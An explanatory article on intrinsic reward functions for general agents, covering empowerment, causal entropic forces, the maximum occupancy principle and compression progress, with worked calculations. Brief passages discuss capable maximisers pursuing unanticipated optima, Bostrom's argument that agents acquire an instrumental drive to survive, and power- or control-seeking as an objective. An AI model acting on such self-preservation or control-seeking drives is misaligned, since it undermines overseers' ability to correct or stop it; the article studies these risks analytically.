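# Intrinsic reward functions for general agents and their risks at high capability

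## Intrinsic rewards and the mathematics used to define them

An intrinsic reward function rewards an artificial agent for something about its own situation, such as how much it is learning or how much control it has over its surroundings, without reference to any task. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most researchers who use intrinsic rewards add them to an ordinary task to make a program explore. Some have proposed them as objectives in their own right, general enough for any agent in any environment. That proposal raises safety questions, because a very capable agent would look for the best way to maximise whatever the function rewards, even one that nobody had anticipated.

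### Agents, policies and returns

*AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online introduction to the theory of general agents, describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a turn-based game. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The *state* is the condition of the environment at that moment, in enough detail that the state and the next action alone determine the probabilities of what follows. An agent often sees only part of the state and has to infer the rest. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far.

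Agents in this theory maximise a *return*, the sum of their future rewards, and not the next reward alone. Usually the sum includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each later reward a little more:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first is multiplied by about 0.35. The *horizon* is how far ahead the agent has to look. It is either a fixed last step or, under discounting, the point beyond which the remaining rewards hardly matter. If the agent receives a steady reward, the first 22 steps account for 90 per cent of the return at γ = 0.9, and the first 230 do at γ = 0.99. Much of the worry about capable agents depends on the horizon, since an agent with a long one will give up a lot of reward now for a better position later. The expected return of a policy is its *value*, and a policy is optimal if no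 other policy has a higher value.

### Intrinsic reward and task reward

A task reward, or extrinsic reward, is given for something the designers specified, such as winning a game or carrying a cup across a room without spilling. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it to the goals that supervisors or employers set. The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it describes behaviour done for its own sake rather than as a step towards solving a practical problem. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) started from this idea and tried to give machines a counterpart to it.

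In the strict sense, a machine's reward is intrinsic if it depends only on the agent's own knowledge, predictions or control over its surroundings. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, states this condition as a limit on the program that calculates the reward, which may use what the agent observes during its lifetime but no hidden facts about the environment. The same event can therefore earn a different reward the second time. *VendiRL* (2025), which presents a method for learning varied skills, treats such changes as typical of intrinsic rewards, because they often depend on a neural network that is still learning.

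The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is not sharp. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, considered the question from an evolutionary perspective and concluded that the two lie on a continuum. Usage also varies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training language models, classes a reward for putting the answer inside the correct tags as intrinsic because it helps learning, while correctness is the real aim. By the strict test, that is a task reward because people chose the tags.

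Intrinsic rewards are useful in practice because task rewards may be rare. If a robot earns a point only at the exit of a maze, and must make twenty correct left-or-right choices to get there, choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, the robot gets no reward to learn from. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a paper on exploration methods, recommends adding an intrinsic signal because task rewards can be sparse and delayed, and the signal provides feedback in the meantime.

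Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, had the more ambitious aim of finding a single utility function that would serve very different systems. Designers build most utility functions for one system and one task, and have to translate the task into that system's terms. Sugar concentration is a good guide for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person, but none of these is useful to the other two. They hypothesized that a similar general function helps real animals survive, since one wrong action can be fatal and an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

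### An exploration aid or a whole purpose

These two motives lead to two uses of the same formulas, and discussions of risk often run them together. In the first use, the agent still has a task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \eta_t\, r^{i}_t,$$

where $r^e$ is the extrinsic part, $r^i$ the intrinsic part, and η a weight that the designers can reduce over time. Ideally the bonus does its work early and then disappears, leaving the agent with the task alone. Bonuses do usually shrink as the agent grows familiar with a place, according to the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the same review warns that an uncorrected bonus can change which policy is optimal, so that the agent ends up favouring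 novelty over the task.

In the second use, there is no extrinsic reward $r^e$, so the agent has only the intrinsic reward to pursue. A bonus that fades in familiar territory lets an agent with a task concentrate on that task, but it gives an agent with no other reward a reason to seek unfamiliar territory for as long as it can reach any.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies this second use by setting training aside and working out which policies exactly maximise each reward. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. On its first move, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display running, with digits and colours that follow odds the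 agent already knows. Under a standard novelty bonus, which gives less reward for an observation the more often the agent has seen it, every optimal policy skips inspection over any fixed span of 64 steps or more. The running display spreads the counts over more kinds of observation, so it yields more reward than the dark one, even though the agent learns nothing from it. Maximising a reward designed to encourage exploration therefore makes the agent give up the one fact it could not count on learning by waiting.

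The machine is a deliberate construction, so it proves that such a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. What a maximiser will do depends on how rewards are combined over time as well as on the reward formula. With the same bonus, every policy earns an infinite total if the agent adds up rewards over unlimited time, and zero if it takes the long-run average per step. In both cases the agent has no preference between the modes.

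### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial agent designed to place no final value on its own survival would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have an instrumental reason to survive, because it could then do more to achieve its final goals.

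Knowledge is normally instrumental in the same way. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024), a theoretical study of reward bonuses, illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed brings a guaranteed reward of 21. A neighbouring bush has a 10 per cent chance of offering something better, but crawling to it reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, it should stay and eat. If it looks far enough ahead, it should make the trip, because it can stay on the bush if the better food is there and otherwise return to the weed for good. In both cases, the value of the information is exactly what it adds to the caterpillar's meals.

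If the caterpillar is instead rewarded only for information, it tries the bush whatever its discount factor, because it can learn nothing from the weed. Once it has tried the bush, it has no reason to eat from either plant. Most agents want knowledge, predictability or a wide choice of actions as a means to something else, and have a natural stopping point when they have enough for the job. An agent whose whole purpose is an intrinsic reward wants one of these as an end in itself, so it lacks that stopping point.

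### Measuring information in bits

Most of the proposals use information theory, which is attractive because quantities in bits are defined without reference to what the observations are about. The same definition therefore applies to a camera, a thermometer or a stream of text.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a random outcome:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits. The caterpillar's question about the bush has only 0.47 bits, because the answer is "no" nine times in ten.

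*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells an observer, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty that the second variable removes:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

If a wire carries the results of fair coin tosses and reverses one in every hundred at random, each received symbol gives the receiver about 0.92 bits of information on the toss, not 0.99, because the receiver cannot tell which symbols are wrong.

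*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution can give:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Suppose a panel has four buttons, two of which light the same lamp while the others each light their own. Pressing all four equally often transmits 1.5 bits per press. Treating the two duplicates as one button, so that each of the three lamps lights a third of the time, transmits 1.58 bits. No pattern of pressing transmits more, so 1.58 bits is the channel's capacity. Mutual information is symmetric between its two variables, but Klyubin and colleagues stress that capacity has a direction, because it assumes full control over the input. This makes capacity a natural measure of influence, and they define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it senses afterwards.

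The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With $P$ as the agent's beliefs after an observation and $Q$ as its beliefs before, the divergence measures how much the observation changed them. If the caterpillar finds food on the bush, its belief that food is there rises from 10 per cent to certainty, a change of 3.32 bits. If it finds nothing, its belief that the bush is poor rises from 90 per cent to certainty, a change of 0.15 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of the original question. In general, the expected divergence between new and old beliefs equals the mutual information between the unknown fact and the observation. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in this example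 would make the divergence infinite.

*Kolmogorov complexity*, the measure associated with compression, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. It applies to a single string and needs no probabilities. A program of a few hundred bits can print a million alternating zeros and ones, while printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly requires a program nearly a million bits long. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so working systems have to use an ordinary compressor instead, which gives an upper limit.

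### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, and many theoretical results about what a maximiser would do are based on it. It treats every environment that a computer program could simulate, including the reward rule, as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It initially gives an environment ν the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. This weighting follows Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out as a sum over programs. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected return across the hypotheses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what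 might follow human-level AI, explains that other agents can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but none earns more on average across all computable environments under those weights. The report also notes that AIXI needs no exploration bonus, because it seeks information when that should raise its later reward and stops once it is certain enough. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation, and Aslanides adds that a sufficiently dogmatic set of starting weights can make it perform arbitrarily badly.

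AIXI maximises the reward its environment sends, but theorists can replace that reward with another quantity. Knowledge-seeking agents, for instance, keep AIXI's beliefs and planning but get their utility from information about the environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the model to a wide class of utility functions and shows that some condition on them is necessary. For example, no best policy exists for an agent that may press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t, because waiting always improves the reward but waiting forever earns nothing. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which discounting tends to ensure.

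The table sets out the main candidates for an intrinsic objective, with the simple novelty bonus for comparison.

| Objective | What earns the reward | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Capacity of the channel from the agent's next actions to the state that follows | Bits |
| Compression progress | Reduction in the length of the agent's encoded past observations when its compressor improves | Bits saved |
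| Information gain | Divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and before it | Bits |
| Prediction error | Gap between the observation the agent's model predicted and the one it received | The observation's own unit, such as metres or pixel brightness; bits if the model outputs probabilities |
| Surprise minimisation | Observations to which the agent's model gave a high probability | Bits of surprise, as a penalty |
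| Novelty bonus | Observations the agent has seldom made before | A pure number, such as one over the square root of the count |

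## Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it could do next, whether or not it does it. The idea has a precedent in Othello, where "mobility" is the number of moves open to a player. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) notes that players should seek more mobility when all else is equal. Empowerment extends mobility to anything that can sense and act, and it counts distinct results rather than moves, because ten moves with the same result amount to one option.

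### From actions to outcomes

For an agent in state $s$ that looks $n$ steps ahead, empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $A$ is the agent's next $n$ actions, chosen together in advance, and $S'$ is the state after the last of them. The probability of choosing a particular sequence $a$ is $p(a)$. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the choice, and its maximum over every possible $p(a)$ is the channel capacity. Taking the maximum makes the agent's habits irrelevant, so the option of walking counts even for a commuter who always takes the bus.

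In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to counting. As a difference of entropies, the mutual information is

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

If every sequence has exactly one result, the second term is zero, leaving only the entropy of the outcome. This entropy is largest when all $N$ reachable states are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one sequence for each state and choosing among them with equal probability, so empowerment equals $\log_2 N$.

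Suppose an agent on a square grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. Over two steps it has 5 × 5 = 25 possible action sequences. In the open, these lead to 13 cells: its own, the four next to it and eight that are two moves away. Its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, two walls leave only 6 reachable cells, so its empowerment falls to 2.58 bits. If walls enclose the agent on all four sides, every sequence leaves it where it is, and its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$.

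The maximum in the formula matters even here. An agent in the open that chose all 25 sequences equally often would return to its starting cell one time in five, and its actions would convey only 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70, it must less often choose sequences that end in the same cell as others. This distribution serves only to score the cell, and an agent that maximises empowerment need not choose its actions that way.

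Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that, once it has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect. The agent's empowerment is then zero, the same as if it were trapped, so it has a reason to avoid the predator even without a separate reward for survival.

### Noise, sensors and foresight

Suppose that, after the agent's two moves, a gust of wind sometimes carries it to one of the 13 cells at random. If this happens one time in ten, empowerment in the open falls from 3.70 to 2.93 bits. If it happens half the time, empowerment is 1.05 bits, and if it always happens, empowerment is zero. In that last case the agent can still end up in any of the 13 cells, but its moves have no effect on which one.

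Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on an open grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. Far from the box, an agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Near a box that the agent can push and see, empowerment rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that can't be moved blocks the agent's way and lowers empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits. The formula has no term for boxes, so all these differences come from the dynamics of the world and the agent's senses.

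An agent could therefore raise its empowerment without going anywhere, by acquiring better sensors or actuators. In their other 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment as a criterion for evolving bodies. They observe that in a dark world it would favour getting rid of eyes if eyes have some drawback. But if the creature can produce a flash that it can see, empowerment favours keeping both the flash and the eyes, even if they have no other use.

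Empowerment also depends on the horizon $n$. In a 10 × 10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst dead end to 5.52 bits at the best junction, or from 11 reachable cells to about 46. A one-step agent sees only the walls beside it and can't distinguish a small room from an open field. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, point out that an agent looking 100 steps ahead could reach every cell from every other, so all cells would score the same and empowerment would give it no guidance. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because a being that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. This problem arises in small closed worlds, though. Where there is always something further out to control, a longer horizon brings more of it into the calculation.

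The standard definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent commits to all $n$ actions before seeing any results. It therefore underestimates the control of an agent that could watch the wind after its first move and correct with its second. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything observed so far and the whole path counts, not only the endpoint. It uses directed information, a variant of mutual information that accounts for the order of events. Salge and colleagues guessed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios but make the calculation much harder, and most of the work they review is open-loop.

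### Calculating empowerment

In a small world with noise, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with any distribution that gives every action sequence some probability, often an even one, and improves it by repeating two steps. The first step scores each sequence by how distinctive its results are:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(s' \mid s)},$$

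where $p(s' \mid s)$ is the mixture of outcomes under the current distribution. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what follows this sequence and what follows on average. The second step multiplies each sequence's probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The average score climbs towards the capacity.

On the calm grid, the algorithm needs only one round to get from 3.54 bits to 3.70. It needs more rounds when there is noise. For example, an agent might be able to pull a lever, which opens a door half the time, or leave it alone. Choosing the two actions equally often conveys 0.311 bits. The algorithm gradually shifts probability away from the unreliable action and settles on pulling 40 per cent of the time, which conveys 0.322 bits. A lever that always worked would convey a full bit, more than three times as much.

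Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly with their length. With five actions, there are 25 two-step sequences but nearly 10 million ten-step sequences. Salge and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extend those, and prune again. Continuous worlds add another difficulty because the sums become integrals that a program has to estimate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as needing too much computation for a robot to run while it moves.

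*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a shortcut for smooth physical systems. Over a short period, a sensor's future reading is roughly a linear function of the controls plus noise, and engineers have long known how to calculate the capacity of such a channel. The method, called water-filling, divides a limited budget of control effort among the independent directions in which the agent can push the system, giving more to those where a push stands out more clearly from the noise. Without noise, the sensor could distinguish infinitely many positions and the capacity would be infinite.

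Large worlds with cameras and neural networks call for an estimate that an agent can learn. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende developed a variational method for this in 2015, one that replaces an unknown probability with a trained model. Belikov derives a simple one-step version. The agent trains an *inverse model* $q(a \mid s,s')$, which looks at the states before and after a move and predicts which action came between them. If the agent picks its actions with probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, then

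$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid s,S') - \log_2 \pi(A \mid s)\big].$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound that falls short by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The quantity in brackets can serve as the reward for each move. An agent in the open earns $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac15 = 2.32$ bits if it picks its five actions equally often and its model always identifies the action. In a sealed cell the model can do no better than chance, so the reward is zero. Belikov prefers the inverse model to one that predicts the next state, because usually few actions could explain a given move, while many states could follow from a given starting point.

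The estimate can fall short of true empowerment in two ways. First, an untrained model guesses everywhere, so it assigns zero even to open ground, and an agent relying on it would undervalue whatever it hasn't yet learned to control. Second, the estimate depends on the agent's own behaviour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which applies the measure to people's actions, uses the term *effective empowerment* for the mutual information under the policy an agent actually follows. An agent that always does the same thing has an effective empowerment of zero, however many alternatives it has. Training on this quantity therefore rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for being somewhere with many outcomes, while true empowerment rewards only the latter.

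Skill discovery goes further in that direction. The best-known method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), gives the agent a random label $z$ at the start of each trial and trains a second network to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The reward is $\log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$, so the agent learns a recognisably different behaviour for each label. With 32 equally likely labels, it can earn at most 5 bits. The label takes the place of the action sequence in empowerment, but the designers fix the number of labels, so the agent gets no reward for learning more behaviours than there are labels.

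### Balancing a pole without being told to

The best-known demonstration uses a standard problem from control theory, balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The designer normally rewards the controller for keeping the pole upright, but Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, gave it no such goal. At each step, the controller could push the cart left or right. For each of the two possible next states, the program simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten further pushes and used the outcomes to calculate that state's empowerment. The controller then chose the push that led to higher empowerment, and it kept the pole balanced.

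Empowerment is high near the vertical because an upright pole can go either way. Beyond a critical angle, no sequence of pushes affects where the pole is after ten steps, so empowerment there is zero. The peak was slightly off-centre, where a pole leaning a little to one side but swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more than one standing still. The controller could not reach those states by its own pushes, so it settled near the vertical.

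The researchers helped produce this result by counting only the pole's final angle as an outcome when they calculated empowerment, leaving out its speed and the cart's position. Salge and colleagues recommend choosing an agent's sensors as a way to steer it. They also note that the agent won't seek the state people want if that state is not highly empowered. In pole balancing, the desired state and the empowered state are nearly the same. Empowerment would not help a controller that had to lay the pole down gently.

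One hypothesis is that evolution has produced animals that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goals. Salge and colleagues state that neither their review nor the research as a whole is conclusive evidence for this.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made a larger claim from a similar idea. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures:

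$$F(x) = T_c\,\nabla_x S_c(x,\tau), \qquad S_c(x,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(\text{path} \mid x)\,\ln \Pr(\text{path} \mid x)\; d(\text{path}).$$

$S_c$ is the entropy of all the paths the system might follow from $x$ over the next $\tau$ units of time. The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, $T_c$ sets the strength of the force, and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ only fixes the units. A particle near the wall of a box has fewer paths ahead of it than one in the middle, so the force moves it to the middle.

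Their software, Entropica, applied the force to simulated objects. *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (Hewitt, 2013) describes a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot, which ended up balanced upside down, where it had a greater variety of possible motions. In another simulation, a disk too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into it, which freed a third disk inside. In a third, two disks pulled together to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer described the disk simulations as tool use and social cooperation, respectively, arising spontaneously in simple physical systems.

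They proposed the force as a possible link between thermodynamics and intelligence. In an interview for Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross made the broader conjecture that intelligent behaviour in general comes from an agent's effort to keep its future freedom of action. Inside Science remarked that this reverses the plot of science-fiction films, in which machines become intelligent and then decide to take control. Here the drive to take control comes first and produces the intelligence. The same article quoted Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute, who found the paper provocative and "not science as usual".

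The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the claim, and the science writer Philip Ball (2013) came to see why. Ball thought the promotional video for Entropica offered no evidence for its grand claims and no indication of how the software worked, and that Wissner-Gross seemed to be trying "to jump much too far ahead too quickly". Salge and colleagues doubted that the force followed from physics, because someone would first have to derive the "maximum entropy production principle" from thermodynamics, and attempts to do so had failed. If it could be done, they thought, the result would be a simpler "proto-empowerment".

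The critics had a good case against the explanation, but that case doesn't count against the objective. A real pendulum hanging from a pivot does not swing itself upright, because nothing in it responds to the paths it might take later. In the simulation, a program worked out those paths and applied the push. The demonstrations therefore show how a planner with this objective and an accurate model of its world would behave in a few chosen cases, and that behaviour is what matters for judging a proposed reward function. They don't establish that animals, people or pendulums have this objective.

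### The maximum occupancy principle

Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona has a more recent proposal, which rewards an agent for using its options. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)\right].$$

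The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the action's result is. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and γ is the discount factor. An agent scores highest by doing many different things for as long as possible. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes this as the reverse of the usual view that curiosity evolved to serve reward, since food and other rewards are here only a means to keep moving.

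A dead agent has one thing it can do, which is to stay dead, so its entropy is zero from then on. That is enough to make survival worthwhile. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\, H(S' \mid s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]}{\alpha}\right).$$

The agent chooses its actions at random, but strongly favours those that lead to states with many options open. When one action leads to food and all the others to starvation, it almost always chooses the one that leads to food. But the formula gives every available action, even a fatal one, a probability above zero.

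Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared agents that followed the principle with agents that received an ordinary reward, such as one point for each step alive. In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the occupancy agent stored up energy and then visited all four rooms, while the food-seeking agent spent most of its time near one source. In another game, the occupancy agent played a mouse that lured a cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food. It used both directions about equally often, while the agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. On the cart, with the pole free to lean up to 36 degrees, the occupancy agent constantly swung the pole from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. A simulated four-legged robot given no reward learned to stand, walk, jump and spin.

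They also tested an agent rewarded for empowerment in two of the same worlds. In the four rooms, the agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it held the pole close to vertical. Its behavior varied little, and the variety came from errors in approximating empowerment. A more accurate calculation made the agent more monotonous.

In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence around a pet that wandered at random. The fence was open about half the time when β was zero. When β equaled α, it was open almost all the time, and the researchers call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent's reward includes the entropy of the pet's position only because that position is part of the state. The agent would have earned the same reward for releasing a randomly drifting balloon, and none for releasing an animal that then sat still.

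### Where the three objectives differ

The table gives the value of each objective in the grid over two steps, without discounting. For the causal force, it gives the path entropy of an agent that moves at random and stays put when it hits a wall. The windy place is an open area where the wind alone determines each move, and all five moves are equally likely. The occupancy columns exclude moves blocked by a wall, following Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues.

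| Situation | Empowerment | Causal path entropy | Occupancy, α = 1, β = 0 | Occupancy, α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, no wind | 3.70 bits | 4.64 bits | 4.64 bits | 4.64 bits |
| Corner, no wind | 2.58 bits | 2.96 bits | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |
| Open ground, wind decides | 0 | 4.64 bits | 4.64 bits | 9.29 bits |
| Walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these measures score open ground above a corner and a corner above a cell, but they treat wind differently. Empowerment excludes outcomes that the agent doesn't control. Causal path entropy counts random outcomes the same as chosen ones, so the windy place scores as highly as the calm one. With the occupancy measure, the effect of wind depends on β. The agent is indifferent to wind when β is zero and drawn to it when β is positive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this in a version of the four rooms where one room moved the agent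 about at random. A higher β drew the agent into that room, but a higher γ kept it away, because a far-sighted agent needs to be able to find food. In the preprint, they add that a negative β would favour predictable results and so approximate empowerment.

The walled-in agent in the last row scores zero on the occupancy measure only because blocked moves don't count as actions. If it had five buttons that did nothing, it could press them at random and earn 4.64 bits, the same as on open ground. Its empowerment would still be zero, since the buttons have no effect that it can sense. A weakness of the occupancy principle is therefore that the score depends on what designers count as an action, much as empowerment depends on what they count as a sensor.

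The horizons differ too. Empowerment measures what the agent can reach at one moment, $n$ steps ahead, however it gets there, so 25 sequences in the open yield only 13 outcomes. Causal path entropy covers whole paths up to a fixed time τ. Occupancy also covers whole paths, but with no fixed end and with a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Its entropies add up across steps, so standard planning methods can handle it. Empowerment does not add up, so designers who want an agent to plan for it over a long period have to add a rule, such as a discounted sum of the empowerment of each state the agent visits. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the occupancy principle to agents that get only noisy observations and have to plan from their beliefs about the state.

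None of the three takes into account whether an option is worth having. A path to a library and a path to a blank wall count equally if the agent can tell them apart. POWER, a measure Alexander Turner developed to study whether agents seek power, instead values options by the reward they could bring across many possible goals.

The objectives also differ in whether the agent uses an option once it has one. An agent with a single unstruck match has one bit of empowerment, because it can end up with either a burnt match or a fresh one. After striking the match, it has none. An agent that chooses its next state for empowerment will never strike the match, whatever it might light. An occupancy agent with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, whose only actions are to strike or wait, strikes with a probability of about one in six at each step. It will almost certainly use up the match before long, although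 doing so leaves it with no options.

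## Rewarding an agent for compression progress

Compression progress rewards an agent for what it has come to understand, whereas empowerment and related rewards depend on what the agent could do. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA, developed the idea to fix a problem with his own earlier design. In 1990 he had described an agent rewarded for its own prediction error, in the hope that its model would improve wherever the error was high. Such an agent can get stuck watching noise, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead, so that the agent would seek out situations in which it expected to learn something. Over the next two decades, Schmidhuber restated the principle in terms of data compression and claimed that it explains science,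 art and jokes as well as exploration.

### Simplicity and interest

Predicting data and compressing them are nearly the same job. A program that predicts most of a record correctly can store the record as a list of its own mistakes, and a program that assigns probabilities can give likely events short codes. Schmidhuber's online summary, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, therefore measures an observer's grasp of some data $D$ by the number of bits the observer needs to encode them. Write $O(t)$ for the observer's state at time $t$, which includes what it knows and how it compresses, and $L$ for the number of bits. The *subjective simplicity* of the data is

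$$B(D,O(t)) = -L(D,O(t)),$$

and their *interestingness* is the change in simplicity:

$$I(D,O(t)) = B(D,O(t)) - B(D,O(t-1)).$$

If an observer's encoding of a drawing shrinks from 900 bits to 700, $B$ rises from −900 to −700 and $I$ is 200 bits. Schmidhuber also calls $B$ beauty, so on his account a thing can be both beautiful and boring. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) had made beauty proportional to the number of bits, without the minus sign. Taken literally, that would make interest negative when the observer learns.

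Both quantities depend on the observer as well as the data. A program that compresses the digits of π using only counts of how often each digit follows another needs about 3.32 bits per digit, the same as for random digits. An observer that finds a formula for π needs only a few hundred bits for the formula and a few more for the number of digits.

For an agent, the data are its whole history $h$ of actions, observations and rewards. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, defines the reward for one step of learning as a comparison of two compressors, which in its simplest form is

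$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t,\, h_{\le t+1}) - C(p_{t+1},\, h_{\le t+1}).$$

Here $p_t$ is the compressor before the agent learns from its latest observation, $p_{t+1}$ is the compressor afterwards, and $C$ is the number of bits each needs to encode the history. Both must encode the same history, including the latest observation. If the designers instead compared the old compressor on the old history with the new one on the longer history, each observation would add bits to the second count and lower the reward, so the agent would do best to see as few new things as possible.

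### Three streams of digits

Suppose an agent can watch any of three streams, each 3,000 binary digits long. The first alternates between 0 and 1, and the agent already has a rule for that. The second records coin tosses. In the third, the digits come in groups of three, where the first two are coin tosses and the last is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The agent can't find this rule by counting single digits or neighbouring pairs, because any two digits in a group are independent. Suppose it eventually notices the rule, which takes 40 bits to write down.

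| Stream | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating digits, rule already known | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Every third digit follows from the two before | 3,000 | 2,000 + 40 = 2,040 | 960 |

Only the third stream earns the agent a reward, and only once, because what remains of it is noise. Another 3,000 digits would take 2,000 bits to encode with either the old compressor or the new one. Schmidhuber makes the same point by noting that a dark room and a screen of static are both boring, since the room soon becomes perfectly predictable and the static never becomes predictable.

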